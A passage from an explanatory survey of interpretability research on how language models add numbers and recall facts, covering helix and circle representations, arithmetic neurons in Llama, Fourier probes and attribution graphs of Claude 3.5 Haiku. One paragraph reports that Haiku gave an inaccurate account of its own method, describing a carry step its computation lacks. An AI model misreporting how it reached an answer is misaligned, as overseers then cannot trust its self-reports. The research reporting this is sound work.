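| 21 or 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
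| 20 or 24 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 12 or 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 122 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

On the period-100 circle alone, 22 scores 0.002 higher than 21, and a little noise in the model's vectors would reverse the order. The period-2 circle adds a gap of 2 between them. The circles with small periods don't separate 22 from 12 or 32, so those two score closest to 22 within the hundred. None of the four circles separates 22 from 122, so a model needs the linear term or a longer period to do that.

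A model could in principle add two numbers along a line instead of on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried this with GPT-J's own representations. Their line fit very well ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. They conjecture that models use circles to protect against their own imprecision. The test was preliminary, and a network might learn a much better linear method than the one they tried.

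### Testing the helix inside three models

The experiments used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of them, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. The two older models did far better than in the experiments of Nikankin and colleagues. The numbers were smaller here, and each prompt included an instruction such as "Output ONLY a number", which Kantamneni and Tegmark found improved the results considerably.

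A formula can fit a model's vectors well without capturing what the model uses. To test for use, they patched the fit itself into the model:

1. Take a sum the model solves, such as 18 + 4, and a second sum that differs only in its first number, such as 57 + 4.
2. Fit the helix to the model's vectors for the first number at some layer.
3. Run the model on 57 + 4, but replace the vector for 57 with the fitted helix point for 18.
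4. Measure how much the logit of 22 rises.

They repeated this over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with several alternatives. One was the model's real vector for 18, which serves as a benchmark. Another came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA with nine directions uses as many numbers to describe each vector as the helix does, and its directions can be any directions. The table gives the largest effect at any layer of GPT-J for addition and five other tasks.

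| Task | Real vector | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| $a \div 5$, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real vector, more than PCA did. A ninth-degree polynomial, which also has nine adjustable terms, recovered only 37%. The fit still worked on numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had held out. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting fit had no causal effect, so the formula cannot fit just any data. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector.

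The helix does worse than PCA for division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$, so GPT-J's vectors must contain information about numbers that these tasks need and the helix misses. This is surprising for $x-a=0$, which only requires copying $a$. The helix thus describes the part of a number's representation that matters for adding and subtracting, but not the whole representation.

### From two helices to a third

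The Clock account also predicts that the model builds a helix for the sum at the end of the prompt. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix for $a+b$ to the residual stream at the last token. At some layers, this nine-parameter fit, which depends only on the sum, restored the answer better than PCA with 27 directions and no such constraint.

They then divided GPT-J's components by function. Of the 20 most important attention heads, 11 copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Five heads, mostly in layers 24 to 26, write the helix for the sum into the logits, and the remaining four do some of both. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 look more and more like the helix for $a+b$, and later components use most of what these MLPs write. From layer 19 on, the MLPs write more directly to the logits.

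GPT-J could complete 80% of the prompts with only about 1% of its neurons (4,587) kept. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each of these neurons as a sum of linear and cosine terms in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with the modelled ones preserved about 75% of the performance. The neurons show the same split, with the terms in $a$ and $b$ dominating before layer 19 and the terms in $a+b$ dominating afterwards.

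These experiments do not directly show the model adding angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use the angle-addition identities to turn two helices into a third, but they could not isolate that computation and acknowledge that they do not know how it works. If GPT-J represents every number as a helix, any method of adding, including a large collection of loose rules, would leave a helix for the answer at the last token. The experiments establish the format of the inputs and the output and show which layers connect them, but the evidence that GPT-J uses the particular method implied by the name "Clock algorithm" is circumstantial.

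The account is weaker still for Llama3.1-8B. A fitted helix works well for the first number, but the helix for $a+b$ has less effect at the last token than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream, allow other methods. They also note that the Llama3-8B neurons Nikankin and colleagues described behave differently from the GPT-J neurons in their own study, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

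GPT-J's mistakes fit addition on circles rather well. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Faulty carrying doesn't seem to explain the low answers, since they were no more common when the final digits added up to 10 or more. The model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10 across the possible answers, so numbers 10 away from the right one have nearly as high a logit, as 12 and 32 do in the table for 18 + 4. The logits also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why the low answers outnumber the high ones.

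### Months, weekdays and hours

Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle with 12 positions, and it represents weekdays and hours on circles of their own. Feucht and colleagues found that when the model is asked which month comes six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the neurons it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 into February. It does this instead of moving six steps around the circle of months.

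The model answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within 12, as in three months after June, but only 55% of those that passed December. This is the first sign that it does not add months on a 12-month circle, where going from December to January would be a step like any other.

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions in the residual stream such that swapping the activations along them between two prompts swaps one chosen quantity. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months separately, and the answer changed as expected more than 90% of the time. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked far less often, and they could now swap the answer itself, so the two inputs seem to merge in that MLP. They could not merge on the circle of months, because probes did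 not find that circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

Next they patched activations between tasks. Activations from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, activations from a question about six months after August made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14. More than 60% of these patches produced the predicted sum, and none produced a month. Some of the successes were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, which is the same ambiguity as the tie between 22 and 122 in the scoring table. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves the hundreds unspecified because month sums are never that large.

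The patched sum was also right in 63% of the questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, where the sum was 30. In these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues trained probes for every period up to 150 on ordinary addition and could reliably recover periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100. They then looked for neurons in layer 18's MLP whose output vectors point in the directions that carry the sum. Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, passed the threshold. The table shows the model's accuracy when the researchers set those 28 neurons to zero, and when they instead set every other neuron in the MLP to zero.

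| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in that MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |

As the sum increases, the activation of each of the 28 neurons rises and falls with a fixed period, and the neuron writes to the plane of the circle with that period. The neurons form six clusters, one for each period, and the clusters write in orthogonal directions, so the circles do not interfere.

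The outputs of the neurons in a cluster combine, so no single neuron's output has to point to the answer. For the prompt "four hours after 18:00", Feucht and colleagues drew each active neuron's output as an arrow on its circle, scaled by the neuron's activation. The arrows add up to one that points to about 72° on the period-10 circle and about 144° on the period-5 circle. Both angles represent a remainder of 2.

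Some neurons show how a model could do the multiplication in the angle-addition identities. In questions about hours, neuron 8887 multiplies two readings. One is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other responds to offsets such as six or eleven, which leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five. The product combines the two inputs much as a term like $\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b$ does. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons separate the inputs this way in questions about hours. In plain sums none do, and both readings respond to both numbers. This is more than Kantamneni and Tegmark could show for GPT-J, but it does not show that the cluster as a whole computes the identities.

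Two neurons have period 2. One is active when the sum is odd, and the other when both addends are even. When the researchers silenced only these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its immediate neighbours. This fits the proposal by Zhou and colleagues that small periods serve to "sharpen" the answer, and it matches the scoring table's prediction for a model without its period-2 circle.

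Changing the circles directly also changes the answer. Feucht and colleagues took probe directions learned from ordinary sums and used them to rewrite the angles in questions about months, so that a sum of 7 became a sum of 6. On average the model then answered June instead of July. They had to write the new position at ten times the original distance from the circle's centre, and even then the result varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January". They take this to mean that the circles in layer 18 do not fully override what later layers compute.

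The study is also limited to a single model and leaves out subtraction. The researchers set the threshold for picking the 28 neurons by eye, and it probably missed some with long periods, because most of the drop from 95% to 86% came from sums of two large numbers. The weekdays did not line up with the numbers 1 to 7 in any natural way. In some experiments, for example, Monday behaved like 5. The researchers also did not examine how later layers turn 14 into February. The 86% figure comes from a model in which one MLP kept only 28 neurons and the other 31 MLPs were intact, so it does not mean that 28 neurons suffice for addition.

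### When training produces usable circles

Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 are weak evidence that language models add numbers on circles. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these spikes in every system they examined, including language models that are not transformers and word vectors that predate large models. The spikes also appeared in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model.

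For computation, it matters whether a simple classifier, called a probe, can read a number's remainder from its vector. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text. For remainders modulo 10, probes on a transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Probes on an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored at chance, even though the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger.

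The explanation is a piece of statistics. Sort the $N$ numbers into classes by remainder. The power at period $T$ and its harmonics, $\Phi_T$, depends only on how far apart the class averages lie:

$$\Phi_T = N\cdot \mathrm{Tr}(S_B)$$

$S_B$ is the variance between the class averages. The formula leaves out how widely individual numbers scatter around their own class average. With enough scatter, numbers ending in 2 overlap with numbers ending in 3, even if the two averages are far apart. Fu and colleagues prove that a classifier can work only if there is a spike, but that a spike of any size can exist when no classifier works.

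Models developed the separable kind of structure only with the right combination of data, architecture and training method. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn at the same overall frequencies, the spikes remained but the probes' performance fell to chance. Keeping the sequences of numbers but moving them into unrelated texts cut the score for period 10 from 85 to 29. A model therefore learns much of its arithmetic structure from what appears near each number in text.

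Models trained only on sums also developed near-perfect classes for 2, 5 and 10 when they learned nine-digit addition with each number split into blocks of three digits. Every output block is a sum modulo 1,000, so the model has to work with remainders. Models that learned three-digit addition, with each number as one token, did not have to do this, and what they learned varied with the training method and the random starting point. Training on sums in base 15 gave classes for 3, 5 and 15, so the periods also depend on the notation.

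Fu and colleagues warn against inferring structure from spikes alone and name the 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues as an example. All four of that paper's authors also co-wrote the warning. The warning applies less to Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose case rests on patching, and to Feucht and colleagues, who steered the circles and silenced the neurons. Fu and colleagues also report that pretrained models of up to 671 billion parameters have near-perfect classes for 2, 5 and 10, so Llama's circles are probably usable.

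A model may not add with the usable classes in its stored vectors. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, compared Llama3.1-8B with Gemma4-12B, a 2026 model that reads images as well as text and writes numbers one digit at a time. In each model they found a set of directions that controls the answer to a sum, and kept only the 11 closest to the circles. These 11 recovered about 84% of the full set's effect in Llama and about 23% in Gemma. Steering along the circles made the intended number Llama's top prediction in 52% of attempts, but hardly beat chance in Gemma. Gemma's activations do show a circle of period 10 in late layers, but steering stayed near chance at every layer and prompt position tested, so a badly chosen site does not explain the failure. So far, the evidence that models add on circles is good for Llama and GPT-J and poor for Gemma.

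### Periodic neurons and the rules they resemble

Addition on circles and a bag of heuristics can both describe the same neuron. For example, a neuron of period 10 might have an activation that follows $\cos(2\pi(a+b-2)/10)$ and is zero when the cosine is negative. On the grid of number pairs that Nikankin and colleagues used, its activation would form diagonal stripes ten apart, strongest where the sum is 2, 12, 22 and so on. The prompts that activate it most would all have sums ending in 2, so it would get the label "result ends in 2", a rule about the result modulo 10, with a perfect score.

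The label can also hide the period. The activations of the 28 neurons swing between positive and negative. When a neuron's activation is negative, it lowers the tokens its output vector would otherwise raise, and raises the ones it would lower. For direct rules the labelling procedure multiplies the activation by the score that the output vector gives to the correct answer. If both follow the same cosine, the product is its square:

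$$\cos^2\frac{2\pi(a+b-2)}{10}=\frac12\left(1+\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-2)}{5}\right)$$

The square peaks at sums ending in 2 and 7. The neuron would score about 0.5 for "ends in 2", below the 0.6 threshold, and 1.0 for "leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5". The second label correctly describes when the neuron helps, but it gives the wrong period for what the neuron computes.

The circles account for much of the catalogue of heuristics. Periodic neurons look like rules about remainders and final digits when their activations are plotted on a grid of operand pairs, and one such neuron can match several rules. Six periods and a phase for each neuron can therefore replace a long list of separate rules. The last step is the same in both accounts. On the circles, "even", "ends in 2" and "near 22" each add to the scores of the candidates that fit, and 22 has the highest total. The circle account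 also explains where these rules come from and why they fit together.

The overlap does not extend to every rule. A neuron that raises only answers between 150 and 180 is hard to build from a circle of period 100, which would respond equally to 65, 165 and 265. Among subtractions with numbers up to 300, only about a third of the prompts that most activate a neuron built from that circle alone would have results between 150 and 180. That is far too few to label it a neuron for that range. A linear term could separate 165 from 65 and 265, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for neuron inputs includes linear terms, but nobody has shown that the range neurons in Llama3-8B work this way. The multiplication neuron whose top tokens are all multiples of 13 is even harder to explain with circles, because neither the probes on Llama nor the helix include a period of 13.

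The evidence also has gaps in the layers, number ranges and operators it covers. The 28 neurons sit in one layer, while the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues described runs through the whole second half of the network. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that late neurons raise and lower answers in periodic patterns too complex for simple trigonometric functions to describe. They tested only numbers below 100, while Nikankin and colleagues went up to 300, and GPT-J appears to represent three-digit numbers differently. The helix fits subtraction about as well as addition, but it fits multiplication and division less well, so it challenges the bag-of-heuristics account least for those two operators.

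The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues denied that models use a definite algorithm for arithmetic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark present their result as one. But Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock method may be one of several that a model combines, and they expect Llama to depart from it. Feucht and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues as a precedent for grouping neurons by what they respond to, and do not present their own clusters as a refutation. The remaining dispute is over how much of the model's arithmetic can be described as addition on circles. For sums of numbers up to 100 in Llama-3.1-8B, that description covers the step where the two numbers merge. Neither Kantamneni and Tegmark nor Feucht and colleagues compared it directly with a list of rules on the same set of neurons.

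## Tracing parallel pathways through a model

The neuron labels and the circles both describe what parts of a model respond to, but not which parts feed into which others in computing an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for mapping those connections, with a two-digit sum as one of its first examples. The map for that sum contains many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues had listed, and it shows that some of those rules supply inputs to others.

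### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows which internal features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of every MLP layer using units called features. They use features instead of the model's own neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Much like a neuron, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and activates if a weighted sum of what it reads passes a threshold. It can then contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises both inaccurate reproduction and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, has 30 million features,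 of which an average of 235 are active per token.

For each prompt they want to study, the researchers then do the following:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns and the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream. Hold both fixed from here on.
2. Rebuild each MLP output from the active features.
3. Add back whatever the features missed as an error term, so that the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
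4. Calculate how much each feature, prompt token and error term contributes to every later feature and to the output.

Step 4 is simple because the fixed quantities make every contribution linear. The total input $h_t$ to a feature $t$ is a sum over the earlier nodes $s$:

$$h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t},\qquad A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Their product is the weight of the edge from that feature to $t$. For example, if $a_s$ is 3 and $w_{s\to t}$ is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 1.5 to $t$. Error terms are also nodes, but they have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there.

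A complete graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

The rebuilt model is constructed to match the original's output, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers intervene in the original model, usually by setting a group of features to the negative of their normal values, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

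### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model completes the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To label the features active at the equals sign, the researchers plotted each one's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. They describe two main pathways through the attribution graph.

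| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

The graph in the methods paper also has a pathway of intermediate precision. The pathways meet late in the network, in features for sums ending in 95. These features raise the score of the answer, 95. Almost no feature represents the full answer before the last few layers.

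A size near 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to determine the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105. The model can also do without a carry. Adding only the tens digits gives 8, but the size pathway uses both whole numbers, so its estimate already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

The interventions mostly confirmed that the pathways are separate. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" feature, the whole last-digit pathway weakened, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the size pathway but did not affect the last-digit pathway.

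The matching experiment doesn't support the idea that the model answered 98 because it had added 9 to itself, although the final digit fits. If that were the reason, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The evidence that the two pathways are separable is much stronger than the evidence for what happens inside a pathway once it has been disrupted.

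### Why the last digit needs a lookup table

Each pathway has a middle stage at which one feature recognises a particular combination of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup table features, and they have an argument for why the model needs them. Suppose a feature receives one contribution from the first number and another from the second, adds them, and fires if the total is positive. Writing $h(a,b)$ for that total, it follows that

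$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to fire for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive as well, so the feature also fires for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum is 4 or 6. No single feature can therefore go straight from the two numbers to their exact sum.

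The lookup features avoid this limit because each responds to only one combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A later feature for "ends in 5" combines the outputs of the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs whose sums end in 5. This is memorisation, but of a small table, since there are only 100 combinations of two last digits.

The graph is therefore more structured than a simple vote, although some features still affect the output scores directly. For example, the lookup feature for 6 + 9 also directly raises the scores of numbers ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a change from a bag to a "Graph of Heuristics". They could interpret most of the connections among the features involved in two-digit sums, but the graph is large. In an 18-layer research model they studied alongside Haiku, 2,931 features were prominent on these sums.

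The argument for lookup features also depends on a model's units comparing a single sum with a threshold. According to Ameisen and colleagues, both the transcoder's features and Haiku's neurons do this. Llama's gated neurons can in principle pick out a narrow band of sums without lookup features, so Haiku having a lookup table doesn't mean that Llama has one.

### One lookup feature in many contexts

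Lindsey and colleagues also found the 6 + 9 feature active in ordinary text, including many places that did not look like arithmetic. One was a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements. An observation had started at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. Another was a column of costs that rose by roughly $9,000 a row, from $26,880 to $35,820.

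The most surprising case was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. The graph for the model's prediction of the year contained five features that also appear in plain addition, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if that feature supplies the last digit.

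The feature can also supply an intermediate result. For the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly gives 27. Its features for 4 + 5 push it towards outputting 9, but other features detect that a multiplication follows. Together, they activate later features that use the 9 to reach 27.

The 6 + 9 feature does the same arithmetic in different kinds of prompts, which is evidence against the view that each heuristic is a shallow association with one kind of prompt. It remains unexplained how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition and identifies the numbers to add.

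### The model's description of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum in one word, then asked how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. They computed the graph for the answer in this longer prompt and found the same features as before, with nothing corresponding to carrying a 1.

The model's description is partly right, since the graph does contain a step that combines 6 and 9, but it is wrong about how the model finds the tens digit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model learns to explain addition and to perform it through different aspects of training. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe the school method. It learns to add because training adjusts its weights until the answers are right, whether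 or not the resulting method matches the explanation.

The graph covers a single exchange and only part of the model's computation, so it can't rule out a weak carrying mechanism elsewhere in the model. But the burden of proof is now on anyone who claims the model uses one. A model's description of its arithmetic is weak evidence of how it does that arithmetic, even when the answer is right and the described method would produce it.

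### The same features in ordinary neurons

Some of this picture could come from the transcoder itself, a separate network whose penalty on active features favours explanations made of a few specific parts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by tracing the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly, using gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly, making neurons about as compact a description as learned features.

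For addition, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and looked for neurons whose contribution depends on a property of the sum, such as its last digit. Their measure is the probability that a neuron contributes more on a random sum with the property than on a random sum without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For each of the ten last digits, at least one neuron scored above 0.93. The highest score was 0.999, for sums ending in 1.

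Neurons for the tens digit were common too, but their patterns were noisier, and Arora and colleagues suggest that these neurons instead track the approximate size of the sum. They also searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. Only two stood out, one for odd sums and one for multiples of 5. This fits the evidence that Llama's circles have periods that divide 100, and gives little support to remainder rules for numbers such as 3 or 7 in addition.

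Separate components for the last digit and the rough size of a sum therefore appear in two models studied with two different tools, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of the transcoder. This agreement does not extend to the whole graph. Arora and colleagues searched only for properties of the sum, so their search could not show whether Llama has lookup features for pairs of digits. The last-digit neurons they list are also in layers 19 to 31, after the two numbers have merged in layer 18, so some of them may only read a sum that has already been computed.

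Arora and colleagues also found that the automatically generated descriptions of the last-digit neurons mostly mention dates, lists or numbers in general. For example, the description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017. Someone who read only these descriptions would probably not guess that the neurons take part in addition.

### Separate circuits for separate digits

Haiku's graph has a separate pathway for the last digit but not for the tens digit. The digit circuits that Baeumel and colleagues found in Llama imply a fuller separation. Earlier, in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) found that a one-layer transformer trained only on addition splits the task into parallel streams for the different digits.

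Baeumel and colleagues also ran their swapping test on subtraction, in Llama 3 70B, and in OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows how often the model switched to the predicted hybrid answer.

| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
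| Llama 3 70B, subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These rates use the best threshold for choosing each circuit's neurons, so they are probably somewhat inflated. Swapping the circuit for one digit can also slightly affect other digits. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units circuit in additions raised the probability of the predicted answer by 31 percentage points, but it also raised that of an answer with both the tens and units digits of the other sum by 11 points.

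In both Llama models, the tens circuit is the hardest to swap, as one would expect if Llama, like Haiku, combines a last-digit pathway with an estimate of size. The hundreds digit of a three-digit number roughly gives its size, and the units digit has its own pathway, but the tens digit requires a fairly precise estimate. The noisy tens neurons that Arora and colleagues found also fit this explanation. OLMo does not fit this pattern, because its tens circuit is the easiest to swap in addition and about as easy as the hundreds circuit in subtraction. Different models may well divide the computation differently, and the results are stronger evidence for parallel pathways in general than for any particular set of them.

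Baeumel and colleagues present their circuits as evidence that models do more than apply heuristics, but the contrast is less sharp than that suggests. A units circuit that works independently of the other digits is compatible with the lookup table in Haiku, and neither finding shows that a model performs steps in the order column addition requires. The circuits also separate cleanly partly because these swaps used only sums without carries, where the digits are independent.

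### How much one graph can show

Haiku's transcoder reproduces the MLP layers only approximately, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Error nodes in each graph make up the difference but do not explain it. Such errors can change a model's output. When features replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model and no error terms were added, it chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. Those prompts left out the easiest cases, so the rate would presumably be higher on ordinary text.

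On some prompts, error nodes hide almost all of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malicious code written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace why the model refuses. The graphs also treat attention as given, so they show which information moved between tokens but not why. This matters less for a sum, where attention seems mostly to copy the numbers to the equals sign, than for a multiple-choice question, where finding the answer depends heavily on attention.

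Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. Addition is an especially favourable case because researchers can plot a feature over every possible input. Before they did this, Ameisen and colleagues had mistaken a 6 + 9 lookup feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. Feature labels in less orderly domains probably contain similar mistakes that are harder to catch.

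The interventions do test the graph, but only coarsely, because they change whole groups of features, often at the layers where the effect is largest. Some agreement with the graph is automatic, because the method holds activations fixed up to the layer where the intervention ends. Changes in the model's final answer, such as 1995 becoming 1998, are more informative. Across many prompts, the rebuilt model predicts the effects of a change fairly well one layer later but much less well many layers later, so short links in the graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

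A graph can also be accurate and still divide the computation into the wrong units. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the most concise description, and that some of the less important ones may be by-products of periodic number representations. If Haiku adds using circular representations of numbers, a tool that is biased toward a few specific features could show the computation as "ends in 5" and "near 92". But circles probably do not explain the whole graph, because some important features respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, and a few periodic terms cannot describe those features.

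## How models recall facts

Addition follows a short rule, whether or not a model learns it, but nobody can derive Michael Jordan's sport from his name. A model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" must therefore have stored that fact in some form during training. Researchers ask how a model finds the right stored fact and how the pieces it retrieves combine into one answer. In the best-studied case of recall, several incomplete answers add up to the right one, much as in the scoring by arithmetic neurons.

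### From the name to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", where "Beats Music" is the subject, "is owned by" is the relation, and the correct completion, "Apple", is the attribute.

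To recall a fact, the model's early MLP layers first add information about the subject to the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at this position and counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose layer by layer to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "armor". Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

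A model processes text from left to right, so when the relation comes after the name, this enrichment happens before the model has any information about the question. It has to retrieve many facts about Iron Man in case one is needed.

Next, attention carries information to the last token. Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to earlier tokens over a window of layers. Blocking attention to the subject tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the other tokens cut it by 35–45%. Information about the relation arrived before information about the subject.

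Attention heads then extract the attribute. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the model's final answer as its top token. The same was true of MLP layers in 31%. Just before extraction, the subject's vector ranked the answer about 1,000th among tokens on average, so the heads do more than copy the top entry. The heads also store some of the facts. For 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked a token of the subject to the attribute.

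These figures rely partly on the logit lens, which is only approximate in early layers. The evidence for the order of events is stronger because it comes from interventions.

### Four partial answers

Geva and colleagues describe the last token as sending a query that picks out one attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined the heads individually and found the process less selective. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "is in the country of", and mostly studied Pythia-2.8b, a smaller relative of the Pythia-6.9B model used in the arithmetic studies. They kept only prompts with the right answer among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and the right answer was usually first.

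The researchers listed two sets of wrong answers for each prompt. One contains other facts about the subject, such as "Paris" and "iron" for the Eiffel Tower. The other contains other answers to the same kind of question, such as "Pakistan" and "China" when the question asks for a country. Only the right answer fits both the subject and the question.

Their main tool was direct logit attribution, which splits a token's logit into one contribution per component. They extended it to separate what an attention head reads from different words. A head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its contribution to the logit of token $t$ splits by position $k$ (leaving aside a rescaling step):

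$$h\cdot u_t=\sum_k \alpha_k\,(W x_k)\cdot u_t$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the head's attention to position $k$, $x_k$ is the residual stream there, $W$ is the head's own matrix and $u_t$ is the stored vector for the token. Adding up the terms separately for the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens gives two numbers per head. A head is a subject head or a relation head if the corresponding number is more than ten times the other, averaged over prompts with the same relation. Otherwise it is a mixed head.

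- **Subject heads** read facts from the enriched name. For the Colosseum, one head in layer 17 favours "Italy", "Rome" and "Roman". These heads mostly ignore the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball".
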